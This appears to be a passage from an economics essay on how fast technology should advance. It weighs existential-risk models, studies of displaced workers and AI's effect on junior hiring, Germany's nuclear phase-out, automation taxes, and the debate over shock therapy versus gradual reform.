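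Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that the 2024 model answers this criticism. New technology in that model does increase the danger when people consume the same share of what they could. But since consumption C equals A × x, the formula from the simulation is the same as

A × x² = C²/A.

In this version of the model, better technology always makes the world safer if total consumption stays the same, so Thorstad's objection still applies. This version has more dangerous technologies than the first, but a society can always offset their danger by giving up the extra consumption they make possible.

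They defend this assumption by arguing that if people could not reduce the danger this way, catastrophe would be unavoidable unless consumption fell forever, and the pace of progress would not affect whether catastrophe happened. The pace would indeed not change the chance that humanity lasts forever, but it would still affect how long humanity lasts. A society that stopped at a stage with a 0.01 percent yearly risk would last 10,000 years on average. If it hurried on to a stage where the risk was permanently 1 percent, it would last about a century. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that faster progress can shorten a civilisation's life in a similar way when η is below 1. If Thorstad is right that some dangerous knowledge has no affordable remedy, both people alive now and their descendants could have good reason to delay reaching that knowledge.

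Money can still reduce many technological dangers. A government can pay for secure laboratories and vaccine stockpiles, and can forbid a profitable experiment. Whether these measures are enough probably depends on the technology, so a single formula for all technologies can't settle the dispute.

### Speeding up only some technologies

The result about state risk also assumes that every technology affecting the danger speeds up equally. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that it doesn't cover bringing some technologies forward without the others. Suppose a new tool lets people design dangerous viruses ten years sooner but brings the vaccines against them only two years sooner. The world then spends eight more years exposed to the viruses without vaccines.

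*AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter Faster, please! about the 2024 version, concludes that "slowing AI progress may be the biggest risk of all". But slowing AI is not the same as slowing all technology. The two would be more alike if AI sped up nearly all research, including safety research, as many of its supporters expect. Even then, vaccine trials and international negotiations would probably speed up less than work researchers can do on computers.

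### How to tell whether progress is too fast

If faster progress leads to the same safe state, doubling the pace halves the time people are exposed to danger. The cumulative risk, meaning the sum of the yearly risks, therefore falls if the yearly risk less than doubles and rises if it more than doubles. Suppose the yearly risk is 1 percent and safety is 50 years away at the current pace, which makes the cumulative risk 0.5. Doubling the pace would lower it to 0.375 if the yearly risk rose to 1.5 percent, but raise it to 0.625 if the yearly risk rose to 2.5 percent.

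Applying this test requires knowing how much of the present danger would remain if development stopped. Researchers cited by Trammell and Aschenbrenner used the long record of natural disasters to estimate that the natural risk of human extinction is below one in 870,000 a year. Dangerous technologies haven't existed long enough to provide a similar record. The simulation's 0.1 percent a year matches a figure that the economist Nicholas Stern used in 2007, and isn't a measurement of today's danger.

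People would also need to know how danger changes with pace. Accidents per experiment would be a more useful measure than accidents per year, because the yearly danger can rise after a speed-up that lowers the cumulative risk. If laboratories had as many accidents per thousand experiments in busy years as in quiet ones, hurrying would not seem to add danger of its own. If the rate were higher in busy years, investigators could estimate how steeply it rises with pace. But small accidents are only a rough guide to catastrophes, because a laboratory might become better at preventing spills while working on viruses that would do far more harm if they escaped.

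The effect of faster progress also depends on whether protection improves as technology advances, as wealth grows or only as time passes. For AI, people could compare how quickly developers find and fix dangerous behaviour with how quickly new systems introduce it. If fixes came sooner when development sped up, that would support going faster. If developers took as long to fix each problem however quickly new systems arrived, a faster pace would leave more problems unfixed at any one time. The comparison would still miss problems nobody had noticed.

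## Whether the harms of disruption fade or accumulate

Accelerationists often expect the costs of disruption to be temporary. They expect workers who lose their jobs to struggle for a year or two and then find other work, while society stays richer from then on. Gradualists doubt that these harms fade. If the harms of one change last until the next one arrives, they will accumulate in a society that changes quickly.

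Gradualists often say that these harms "accumulate", which can mean three things. A harm may persist, as when a steelworker who loses his job earns less for the rest of his life. It may cause further harms, as when his town then loses its shops and its doctor. Or it may be irreversible, as when he dies of something he would otherwise have survived.

The fact that the harm lasts is, on its own, a weak argument for going slowly. If a million people lose their trades and each loses five years' pay over the rest of their life, the total is five million years' pay, whether they lose their trades in one year or over twenty. A slower pace helps only if fewer people lose their jobs or each of them loses less. It may reduce the number who lose their jobs because some workers retire. If a working life lasts forty years, about 2.5 percent of the workers in a trade leave it every year, so a trade that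 shrinks by 2.5 percent a year need not dismiss anyone. If it shrinks by 10 percent a year, about three quarters of those who leave would have preferred to stay.

Harms that cause further harms are a better reason to go slowly, because the chain may start only when the first loss is large. A town that loses one in twenty of its employers will probably keep its shops, but one that loses half its employers may not. Irreversible harms matter because people can't go back and apply what they learned from the mistake.

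### Workers who lose their jobs

*Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) uses the quarterly earnings that Pennsylvania employers reported to the state from 1974 to 1986. It compares people who left a firm in the early 1980s, after at least six years there and when its workforce had shrunk by at least 30 percent, with long-serving workers who kept their jobs throughout. Six years after leaving, the displaced workers still earned about 25 percent less than they would have otherwise. Their pay began to fall about three years before they left, and the losses were large even for those who found work at similar firms.

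The size of this loss depends on which workers the displaced are compared with. Someone who keeps the same job for a decade is unusually secure, and many of the displaced workers would have lost their jobs later anyway. In *Choosing a Control Group for Displaced Workers* (2018), Pawel Krolikowski dropped the requirement that the comparison group stay employed throughout. This reduced the estimated long-run loss in his national household survey data from 25 percent to 5 percent. If he is right, the harm to earnings mostly fades.

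Neither result is strong evidence about pace. *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) is more relevant. It used American social security records to follow men who lost steady jobs in mass layoffs. Men laid off when national unemployment was below 6 percent lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their previous earnings over the following decades, while those laid off when it was above 8 percent lost 2.8 years. A disruption fast enough to push unemployment up might therefore double the earnings lost per layoff, although most of the high unemployment in the data came from recessions rather than new technology.

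Some of the other harms of losing a job are permanent. Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, linked Pennsylvania earnings records to deaths. Among men who had worked for the same employer for years, death rates in the year after a displacement were 50 to 100 percent higher than expected, and twenty years later they were still 10 to 15 percent higher. If the increase lasted, a man displaced at 40 would lose 1 to 1.5 years of life expectancy. Workers in poor health may have been more likely to lose their jobs, which would explain some of the difference, though an employer that closes a whole plant has little chance to choose whom to lay off.

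The harm can also reach the next generation. Oreopoulos, Page and Stevens (2008) found in Canadian data that the sons of men who lost their jobs when a firm closed earned about 9 percent less as adults than the sons of similar men who did not. The son's earnings could be lower decades later even if the father found work within a year.

### Places that lost factories to Chinese imports

Chinese exports to the United States grew very quickly from the 1990s and levelled off around 2010. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021), by David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, compares American local labour markets whose industries faced much more competition from these imports with others that faced less, and follows the effects for nearly a decade after the shock stopped growing. In 2019 the more exposed places still had less manufacturing, lower income per person and a smaller share of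 adults in work. Few people had moved away. People leaving work altogether accounted for 86 percent of the manufacturing jobs lost, so other industries had absorbed very few workers.

*Optimal Gradualism*, by Lehr and Restrepo, reports an estimate that individual workers lost a cumulative 7 percent of a year's income between 1991 and 2007 for each percentage point that imports gained in their industry. The paper's model reproduces such losses only if workers leave the damaged industries at just 1.8 percent a year. That is slower than the rate of ordinary retirement, and it would leave half of the workers still there after 38 years. Lehr and Restrepo got the 1.8 percent by fitting the model to incomes, not by counting people who changed jobs.

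In 2025, Autor, Dorn, Hanson and two colleagues studied the same places again, using records that follow individual workers. *Places versus People* reports that total employment in the exposed places had more than recovered by 2019, although the share of adults in work remained low. The new jobs were mostly in health care, education, retail and other services, and they went mainly to young adults and immigrants taking their first American jobs. The former factory workers mostly stayed where they were and never fully made up their lost earnings. A town's total employment can therefore recover while the workers who lost their jobs remain worse off.

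These studies compare places with each other, so they can't show what happened to the country as a whole. If Ohio loses jobs and Texas gains them, the comparison shows a large gap even if the total is unchanged. Caliendo, Dvorkin and Parro (2019) used a model of the whole American economy to attribute about 550,000 lost manufacturing jobs, 16 percent of the decline between 2000 and 2007, to Chinese competition. They also concluded that the country gained overall, partly because goods became cheaper. Autor, Dorn and Hanson accept that consumers gained, but they estimate that average real incomes still fell in a substantial share of local labour markets, even assuming a gain at the high end of the estimates.

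The shock may also have changed American politics. Leibenluft (2026), in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*, cites a growing body of research suggesting that the failure to respond to economic disruption fuelled right-wing populism in the United States and other rich countries. He adds that losing a job or a position in the community harms people in a way that never having had one does not. If he is right, voters may react to a loss years after local unemployment has returned to normal, and the resulting policies then affect people who had nothing to do with the trade.

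### Sixty years of slow wages in Britain

Accelerationists can point out that two decades is a short time in economic history. For Chicago Booth, the economist Erik Hurst traced fears about machines back to 1589, when Elizabeth I refused a patent for a knitting machine. The fears have faded each time as economies adapted, though adapting can take longer than a person's working life.

The economic historian Robert Allen (2009) called the early decades of British industrialisation "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 percent and real wages by only 12 percent. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent. Someone who started work in 1790 would have spent almost an entire career in the pause, and wages would have risen much faster in their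 grandchildren's time.

Allen argues that the pause in wage growth was part of how the economy grew. New machinery increased the demand for capital, so profits rose. Owners of capital saved much of their profit and invested it in more machinery, and wages caught up once there was enough capital per worker. An accelerationist could take this as a defence of the pause, since the low wages helped to fund the later high ones. However, the workers who earned those low wages were dead by the time most of the benefit arrived. Someone who held a person-affecting view in 1790 would have given little weight to wages in 1890.

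Historians dispute both the size and the cause of the pause. Allen's wage figures come from Charles Feinstein, whose cost-of-living index implies that real wages grew slowly. Gregory Clark (2005) used different prices and found that wages rose considerably faster, and Allen replied with a revised index that gave results close to Feinstein's. England's population also roughly doubled between 1780 and 1840, and Britain spent more than twenty of those years at war with France. Both would have held wages down even without mechanisation. Had industry grown more slowly, the larger population might have been poorer still, so slow wage growth during industrialisation does not prove that industrialisation caused it.

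The hand-weavers are a clearer case. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, notes that their wages and employment fell sharply after the mechanised loom spread and put many thousands of artisans out of work. Cheaper cloth made other people better off, and average wages eventually rose, but neither restored the weavers' trade.

### Young workers and AI

The evidence about AI covers less than four years, too short to show a lasting effect on anyone's career. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed American payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million employees a month and ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could do. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the top two-fifths of occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the rest. Young people's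 employment in the top group was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other occupations (0.89/1.10 is about 0.81).

Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by 6 percent. Firms were hiring fewer young people, not dismissing more of them. The drop in hiring was mainly in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to help with them. Shrinking an occupation this way is easier on the people already in it, because it spares them the losses that come with dismissal, but it harms those who never get in.

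The gap grew from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026, which means that each new group of young people finds fewer of these jobs. It doesn't show whether those who missed out earlier have recovered, because most people who were between 22 and 25 in November 2022 had left that age group by June 2026. Evidence from recessions is moderately encouraging. Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz (2012) found that Canadian men who graduated in a typical recession initially earned about 9 percent less. The loss halved within five years and disappeared within ten, as the men moved to better employers. A similar recovery might not happen if the better jobs did not come back.

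Brynjolfsson and his co-authors say their figures do not show that AI caused the gap. When they allowed for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths fell from 18 percentage points to 9. This might mean that something else was hurting educated young people, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, or that AI does best at the kind of knowledge people learn in college. In the second case, the adjustment removes part of the effect it is supposed to isolate. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 percentage points in the payroll records but only 2 in the official American Community Survey, which is small enough to be chance.

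Another problem is that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT appeared, according to the Harvard economist David Deming in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). He suspects remote work is the cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues agree that exposed occupations were already losing ground after a pandemic boom. But they find that these occupations were back to roughly their 2018 and 2019 levels by November 2022, and then fell another 17 or 18 points. Allowing for remote work reduced the gap only from 18 points to 15.

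Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined whether AI had raised unemployment among recent graduates. They used a monthly government survey to compare graduates aged 22 to 25 in June to August 2026 with the same months of the previous four years. They chose summer because new graduates look for work then, and 2026 because it might be the first year with enough AI in workplaces to make a difference. Unemployment did not jump, and it did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. The rate was nearly two percentage points higher when it included graduates who wanted a job but were not searching, but this wider measure also showed no significant increase in 2026.

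Both findings could be right. A graduate who hoped to become a programmer but works in a café counts as employed, even though she isn't on a software firm's payroll. Most graduates also work outside the jobs where hiring has fallen most. And a survey that includes few young graduates can find no significant rise in unemployment even when there has been a moderate one.

EPI's *Class of 2026* argues that AI is probably not behind the weak job market because unemployment has also risen for young workers without degrees. But receptionists, bank tellers and office clerks often have no degree, and their work is highly exposed to AI, which weakens this argument. Brynjolfsson's team found a similar gap among young workers in occupations with few graduates.

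More recent evidence is just as divided. Antoine Bertheau, an economist at the Banque de France, describes a French study of permanent contracts in *Après ChatGPT, moins d’embauches pour les juniors, quels risques pour l’avenir ?* (2026). HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* covers a Statistics Canada study that used labour force surveys up to August 2026. The table compares both studies with the American payroll figures.

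| Source | What it measures | More exposed jobs | Less exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues (United States) | Employment, ages 22–25 | down 11% | up 10% |
| Bertheau (France) | Permanent hires, ages 21–29 | down 28.3% | down 7.5% |
| HeadTopics (Canada) | Hiring rate, ages 15–29 | 3.2% to 3.0% | 4.0% to 3.3% |

In Canada, youth hiring fell more in the jobs least exposed to AI, but a US Census Bureau working paper, *You're (not) Hired*, is consistent with the payroll figures. It compares industries state by state and finds that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the most AI-exposed fifth fell by 12 percent over ten quarters.

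The evidence from Europe is also mixed, according to Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026). In November 2026 the German ifo Institute reported that full-time employment of 20- to 24-year-olds in highly exposed occupations had fallen by 14 percent since 2022, from about 279,000 to 239,000, while total employment in those occupations grew. Two months earlier, the EU agency Eurofound had found no disproportionate effect on young people across 27 countries. The hiring rate for people under 30 fell from 17.9 to 15.9 percent between 2022 and 2025, while the rate for people aged 30 to 49 fell from 10.2 to 8.9 percent, a slightly larger proportional drop.

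If AI is reducing junior hiring, it could also harm people who never compete with AI for work. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) asks how firms will develop experienced workers if AI takes over the tasks on which juniors used to learn. A law firm that hires no trainees for five years saves money at first but is short of senior lawyers ten years later. Each firm might hope to recruit seniors trained elsewhere, but if every firm does this, too few will be trained. Firms that ran short would then have a reason to pay for training again, and the shortage would not matter if AI could do the senior work by then.

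*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues that job losses show up before new jobs do. It separates employment in established American firms from employment in later entrants across 84 industries between 1978 and 1998. If losses do come first, an early count would make the harm look more lasting than it is. Tawil reports that 60 percent of jobs in 2018 were in occupations that did not exist in 1940, though nobody knows how many of the people who lost old jobs took the new ones.

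A harm that seems to be fading can also return if the technology behind it keeps spreading. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) illustrates this with a simulated labour market in which AI workers cost 70 percent of a human wage. When they enter, unemployment jumps 8.3 percentage points above the path without AI. The gap narrows to 2.9 points by the middle of the run, as firms expand and dismissed workers find jobs. But AI workers take a growing share of job openings, and the gap widens again to 4.5 points by the end. Of the dismissed workers, 94 percent find work again at some point, but only 82 percent have a job when the simulation stops. The economy is invented, so these numbers aren't forecasts.

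### Whether present harms should come first

Some critics of AI think people debating its pace have focused on the wrong harms. In a 2021 paper, the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and their colleagues Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell called large language models "stochastic parrots" because they string words together by probability without reference to meaning. The four researchers replied within days to the Future of Life Institute's 2023 pause letter.

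They argued in their statement that the letter ignored harms that were already happening: the exploitation of workers, the use of people's data without permission, a flood of synthetic text and images, and the concentration of power in a few companies. In their view, talk of an AI apocalypse distracts people from these harms and makes the products sound more powerful than they are. They wanted regulation that makes companies disclose what they build and answer for what it does. They also argued that society can choose more than the pace of development, since companies decide what to build and do so for profit.

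This complaint about the pause is reasonable, because stopping work on systems more powerful than GPT-4 would not have helped anyone GPT-4 was already harming. Present harms can be irreversible too. Dutch tax officials who relied partly on a risk-scoring algorithm wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, and some families lost their homes. Investigators can also find the victims of present harms and check whether a remedy works.

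A rule that existing harms always come first would fail for irreparable harms, which people have to prevent while they are still speculative. A government that followed the rule would regulate laboratories only after the first engineered pandemic, too late to prevent it. It is more sensible to weigh how likely each harm is, how bad it would be and how much a policy would reduce it. This will often favour addressing present harms, because people know more about them.

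Three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain provide some evidence on the claim about distraction. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) showed some participants news headlines about catastrophic risks from AI. These participants became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. The experiments did not test whether a minister with one bill to pass, or a foundation with a fixed budget, would neglect one kind of risk for the other.

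The two sides could still support many of the same rules. An audit that requires a developer to document its training data and test its system before release might catch both a biased hiring tool and a dangerous system.

### What accumulates during a delay

Accelerationists reply that the harms of delay accumulate too. If a drug arrives a year late, the deaths it would have prevented that year cannot be undone. If income grows by 2 percent a year and a country loses one year of growth, it will be about 2 percent poorer in every later year than it would have been, with less to spend on hospitals and research. Bostrom counts the deaths that occur while people wait for superintelligence. Those deaths are also irreversible, but blaming them on delay assumes cures that nobody has yet.

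Germany's retreat from nuclear power is a case where researchers have estimated the harm. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the German government shut down eight of the country's 17 reactors within months and set dates for closing the rest. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data on power plants and machine learning to estimate how each plant would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal-fired power and imports had replaced most of the lost output. Their 2019 working paper attributed about 1,100 additional deaths a year to the extra air pollution. The version published in 2022 put the total cost to society at between 3 and 8 billion euros a year, most of it from those deaths.

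The deaths attributed to the phase-out are a statistical estimate, since death certificates don't record it as a cause. The estimate depends on how much fine particles raise mortality and on what would have happened without the closures. But coal pollution is among the better understood causes of death, and the conclusion would hold unless the estimate were far too high.

We have to weigh these deaths against the accidents that the closures prevented. The World Health Organization and other UN bodies estimated in 2005 that radiation from the Chernobyl disaster would eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed. To save as many lives as the coal smoke took, the closures would have had to prevent a disaster of that size about every three and a half years. Other estimates for Chernobyl are much higher, but even at 40,000 deaths, the closures would have had to prevent one such disaster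 every 36 years, in reactors much safer than Chernobyl's. An accident also forces people from their homes and ruins land, but it is hard to see how these harms could make up the difference.

The deaths add up, though the yearly number does not grow, and they stop once cleaner sources replace the coal. But carbon dioxide from the extra coal goes on warming the climate for centuries after the last plant closes.

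The case is strong evidence that restraint can kill people, and that their deaths may go unnoticed because no single event causes them. It is weaker evidence for hurrying with a new technology, because German reactors had run for decades and people knew their benefits and had a fair idea of their dangers. The closures were also abrupt. If the government had closed its coal plants before its reactors, it would still have ended nuclear power, and many of the people who died from coal smoke would probably have lived.

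## Sudden and gradual change in economic policy

Germany shut its first eight reactors within months, but most research on abrupt policy change is about trade and economic reform. Economists have argued for decades about how quickly a government should cut tariffs or sell state firms, and more recently about whether it should slow the adoption of machines that replace workers.

### Why workers lose more from a sudden shock

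In Lehr and Restrepo's model, all workers start with the same ability and the same pay. Then a machine or a foreign supplier becomes able to do some of their jobs more cheaply, and its cost keeps falling. Employers won't pay a worker more than the machine or supplier costs, so pay in the affected jobs falls too. Pay in other jobs rises because the goods that the affected jobs produce become cheaper. Each year a fixed share of the affected workers moves into other work, and in the long run everyone earns more than before.

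The harm to workers depends on how fast pay falls compared with how fast they can move to other jobs. Suppose pay in a trade falls by 30 percent, and each year 5 percent of the workers still in it move to jobs that match their old pay. If pay falls all at once, the average worker spends 20 years on the lower wage and loses six years' worth of the old pay. If it falls evenly over 20 years, many workers leave before it reaches its lowest point, and the average loss is 3.8 years' worth. If 20 percent of the workers could move each year, the losses would be only 1.5 years' worth for the sudden fall and 0.4 for the gradual one. Workers who take longer to change jobs therefore lose more from a sudden fall, and spreading the fall over time saves them more.

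### A tax that fades away

A government can give these workers more time by taxing the new technology. If a machine does a clerk's work for £20,000 a year, the clerk can't earn more than £20,000. A 10 percent tax on the machine raises that limit to £22,000.

The tax creates some waste, because firms keep employing clerks for work that a machine would do more cheaply, but a small tax wastes very little. With a 1 percent tax, firms give up only the machines that would have saved them less than 1 percent. Doubling the tax roughly doubles the benefit to clerks and quadruples the waste, since firms give up twice as many machines and each would have saved them about twice as much on average. A small enough tax is therefore worthwhile whenever an extra pound matters more to a displaced clerk than to the average person. This holds even if the clerk will be better off in thirty years, because she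 is short of money now.

The benefit shrinks as clerks move to other jobs or retire. Once nobody is left in the trade, raising its pay helps no one, and the best tax is zero. In the basic version of the model, the best tax at any date is the sum, over all groups of workers, of

(the group's total pay / spending on the technology) × (χ/χ̄ − 1) × ε.

Here χ is the value of an extra pound to someone in the group, χ̄ is its value to the average person, and ε is the percentage by which the group's pay falls when firms use 1 percent more of the technology. Suppose clerks' total pay is twice what firms spend on the machines, an extra pound is worth 20 percent more to a clerk than to the average person, and using 1 percent more machines lowers clerks' pay by 0.2 percent. The clerks' part of the sum is 2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or a tax of 8 percent. If half the clerks leave and nothing else changes, their part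 falls to 4 percent. Everyone else adds a little to the tax, because the machines raise their pay and an extra pound is worth less to them than to the average person.

The value of χ depends on how much displaced workers have to cut their spending, so the best tax is usually lower if they can borrow or share the risk with others. Lehr and Restrepo found no reliable evidence on these spending cuts and had to infer them from what workers earned.

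The formula compares people living at the same date. If workers spend all they earn, pure time preference cancels out, so an economist who discounts the future heavily and one who doesn't discount it at all would choose the same tax. The tax redistributes mainly between displaced workers and their contemporaries.

### What the taxes would have been

Lehr and Restrepo calculated the best taxes for two changes in the American economy: the automation of routine work, such as clerical and factory jobs, from the mid-1980s, and the growth of Chinese imports from 1991. By 2007, the earnings of people who had held routine jobs in 1985 had grown 16 percent less than those of comparable workers. The ranges in the table reflect different assumptions about whether workers can borrow and share risks.

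| | Automation of routine jobs | Chinese imports |
|---|---|---|
| Affected workers who move each year | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| Best tax at first | 7–16% | 6–15% |
| Later tax, with the fastest phase-out | 2.5% by 2010 | 2% by 2005 |
| Welfare of affected workers without the tax | down 1–3% | down 10–12% |
| Welfare of other workers without the tax | up 8% | up 0.6% |
| What affected workers gain from the tax | 2–4 points | 1–3 points |
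| What other workers lose from the tax | 1–2 points | 0.01–0.05 points |

The paper's introduction gives narrower ranges for the early taxes, 7.5 to 10 percent on automation and 5 to 10 percent on imports. In either version, the automation tax turns the affected workers' loss into a gain in most cases. Workers affected by Chinese imports, a much smaller group at about 1.6 percent of the workforce, still bear most of their loss under the import tax.

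If workers can save, the best policy holds back almost all of the automation for about five years. This has the same effect as announcing the technology in advance, so that people can save and look for other work. A tax on automation may also lead workers to stay in a declining trade. If it does, the best tax falls faster, and in some versions the government ends up subsidising the machines to encourage the last workers to leave.

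Paying displaced workers directly would be better than any tax, because firms could then use every machine that saved them money. But the government would have to know which workers had lost pay because of the technology. The United States has a programme for workers displaced by trade, but its payments rose by less than one cent for every dollar of earnings that a region lost to Chinese competition. More generous benefits for everyone on a low income would mostly go to people the technology had not harmed.

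These results are less favourable to gradual mitigation than they first appear. Lehr and Restrepo also estimated that, with no taxes, welfare would have been 0.42 percent lower if the machines had improved at half the speed, and 0.05 percent lower if the Chinese exporters had. A tax raises money that the government can hand out, and the firms that benefit most from the machine can still buy it. If engineers take longer to develop the machine, workers get the same extra time, but there is no revenue and nobody has the machine in the meantime. With the best taxes in place, faster invention always raises welfare in the model, because a government that wanted slower change could raise the tax.

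Lehr and Restrepo would therefore let engineers invent as fast as they can and have the government phase in the use of the inventions. They may still underestimate the value of going slowly, because they assume in their calculations that any number of people can retrain at once. They mention crowded retraining as an important reason for gradualism that they did not explore.

### Workers who cannot borrow

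Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, give a different reason for slowing automation. In their model, displaced workers expect their pay to recover once they find or train for new work, but they can't borrow to support themselves until then. Firms decide how much to automate by comparing present and future profits at the market interest rate, without considering how badly displaced workers need money in the first few years.

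Suppose slower automation would give a displaced worker £1,000 more this year and £1,100 less next year. A firm that can borrow at 5 percent would refuse those terms, but a worker who would otherwise fall behind on the rent might accept them. Because the firm and the worker value early income differently, a government that combines a tax with the right labour-market programmes can slow automation in a way that helps displaced workers and leaves others no worse off. It would have a reason to do this even if it did not care about inequality.

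In the version of their model that Beraja and Zorzi fitted to the American economy, the best tax starts at about 5 percent, rises to 7 percent over a decade and falls to roughly zero by the twenty-fifth year. With this tax, automation takes 22 years to get halfway instead of 16. Displaced workers gain the equivalent of 0.8 percent of their consumption, while other workers lose 0.19 percent and later generations, who have not yet started work, lose 0.08 percent.

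The two papers recommend similar taxes but disagree about when a government could do without them. Lehr and Restrepo would tax the technology even if everyone could borrow freely, because displaced workers would still be poorer than others. In Beraja and Zorzi's model, the reason for the tax disappears if the government can lend to displaced workers or insure them well enough. An accelerationist could accept their analysis and propose generous loans instead of slower automation. Beraja and Zorzi doubt that governments can fully solve the problem this way. Wage supplements would cost about $20,000 per worker to help the average affected worker as much as the tax does, and the total would far exceed what the United States budgets for workers displaced by trade.

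### Colombia's tariffs

Colombia cut its effective tariffs (including surcharges and other barriers) on manufactured imports from about 75 percent in 1990 to about 25 percent for most industries by 1992. The government had planned to cut them gradually, but it feared that firms would not take a slow reform seriously and that opponents might stop it halfway.

Lehr and Restrepo conclude that Colombia cut tariffs too quickly. Their best path also begins with a large immediate cut, but leaves tariffs at a quarter of their original level after ten years. They estimate that only about 3 percent of workers in the exposed industries moved to other industries each year. Colombia's pace would have been right only if about 20 percent had moved each year.

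But the gain from going more slowly seems small. In their model, the actual reform reduced displaced workers' welfare by 10 to 12 percent and raised everyone else's by 2.4 percent. A gradual reform would have reduced the displaced workers' loss by one or two percentage points and lowered everyone else's gain by 0.1 to 0.2 points. Displaced workers were only 3.4 percent of the workforce, so their benefit averages at most 0.07 points across all workers. The model gives roughly 30 percent more weight to an extra peso that goes to a displaced worker. Even with that weight, the largest benefit only about matches the smallest loss to everyone else on these rounded figures.

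The model also leaves out the Colombian government's worry that opponents would reverse a gradual reform. If going slowly had created a one in ten chance of full reversal, the workers who gained 2.4 percent would have lost 0.24 percent on average, more than they lose from gradual reform in the model. Lower tariffs also make imported parts cheaper, and *Complements or Substitutes?* (Muñoz-Morales and Zárate 2026) shows that the effect on Colombian workers depends on whether firms use those parts alongside labour or instead of it.

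### The political arguments after communism

When the communist governments of Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union fell between 1989 and 1991, their successors had to free prices, open their countries to trade and decide what to do with thousands of state firms. Supporters of "shock therapy", also called the "big bang" approach, wanted to do most of this within a year or two, while gradualists wanted to proceed in stages.

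The main political argument for speed was that the opportunity would not last. The old officials and factory managers were disorganised and the public was ready to accept sacrifices, but in a few years the managers might have regrouped and the public might have lost patience. A fast reform could also bind later governments, because a new government can hardly take back all the factory shares that millions of people have been given.

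Reforms can also depend on one another. Lecture notes from the Athens University of Economics and Business list this as an argument for a big bang. If a government tells a factory to seek profit but still fixes prices, the factory will make whatever the planners have overpriced. Freeing prices without allowing new firms to compete may simply let a monopoly charge more.

The best-known theory of reform in stages comes from Dewatripont and Roland's *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty* (1995), which starts from the fact that nobody knew how the reforms would turn out. Suppose a package is equally likely to gain the country 100 or cost it 120. Voters would reject it because it loses 10 on average. But suppose the first part would reveal which outcome to expect, and trying it and then reversing it would cost 20. The country would then have an even chance of completing the reform and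 gaining 100 or reversing it and losing 20, for an average gain of 40. Voters who would reject the whole package might therefore agree to begin it. This advantage disappears if the first part reveals nothing, or if waiting or reversing it costs too much.

Dewatripont and Roland also recommend beginning with reforms that create supporters for the next ones. Investment may also respond better to a gradual programme. A company has a reason to delay building a factory if it thinks the government may soon abandon a big-bang reform, while a successful first stage of gradual reform gives it more confidence to invest. In the 1993 version of their paper, they add that this investment can make a gradual reform harder to reverse.

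Dewatripont and Roland studied the cost of compensating workers who lose their jobs, in a model where the government can't tell who would easily find another. Suppose a factory has 100 workers, half of whom would leave for £5,000 and half only for £20,000. To close it at once, the government must offer everyone £20,000, for a total of £2 million. If it first offers £5,000 and later £20,000, the total is £1.25 million, provided the first group doesn't hold out for the better offer. They find that restructuring in stages is best when compensation weighs heavily enough on the budget.

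Both camps wanted to make reform irreversible. According to *The Role of Political Constraints in Transition Strategies*, advocates of rapid reform relied on speed to constrain later governments, while gradualists relied on building support at each stage. The gradualists' method can fail because a partial reform also creates people who want it to stop there. In the early 1990s, some Russian traders bought oil at the controlled domestic price and sold it abroad for many times as much. They therefore had good reason to support free trade in oil but oppose lifting the price controls.

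### Poland, Russia and China

Poland freed most prices and opened its borders to trade at the start of 1990. Its output fell for two years, then recovered, and by 1996 had passed its 1989 level. Russia freed most prices in January 1992 and had privatised most of its industry by the middle of 1994. Its output fell by about 40 percent before steady growth began in 1999. China started in 1978 by letting farm households sell what they grew above a quota. For years it used both planned and market prices, and it kept its largest firms under state ownership. Its economy grew by almost 10 percent a year for three decades.

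Supporters of speed usually cite Poland, and gradualists cite China, but neither country's reforms were entirely fast or entirely gradual. Poland freed prices quickly but took years to privatise its large firms. Ukraine reformed more slowly than Russia in the early 1990s, and its economy shrank even more.

The countries also started from very different positions. About 70 percent of Chinese workers were in farming in 1978, so new factories could hire people from the countryside while the state firms kept running. Most Russians worked for the state, many in factories whose products nobody would buy at market prices, so new industries needed workers and buildings that old ones were using. Russia was also losing its trading partners as the Soviet Union broke up, and its government could barely collect taxes. In Poland, most farmland was already private, Western markets were close, and Western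 governments forgave about half of what the country owed them. If Russia had copied China's policies in 1992, it would have done so without China's large farm workforce or functioning state.

The state of the economy also influenced the choice of pace. Polish prices were rising by more than 50 percent a month in the autumn of 1989, and Russian shops were nearly empty two years later. Governments in that position may reform suddenly because they can't wait. Comparing their results with China's is therefore an unfair test of sudden reform, because China had time to move gradually. Countries that start in crisis are likely to do worse even if sudden reform was the right decision.

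### Privatisation and deaths

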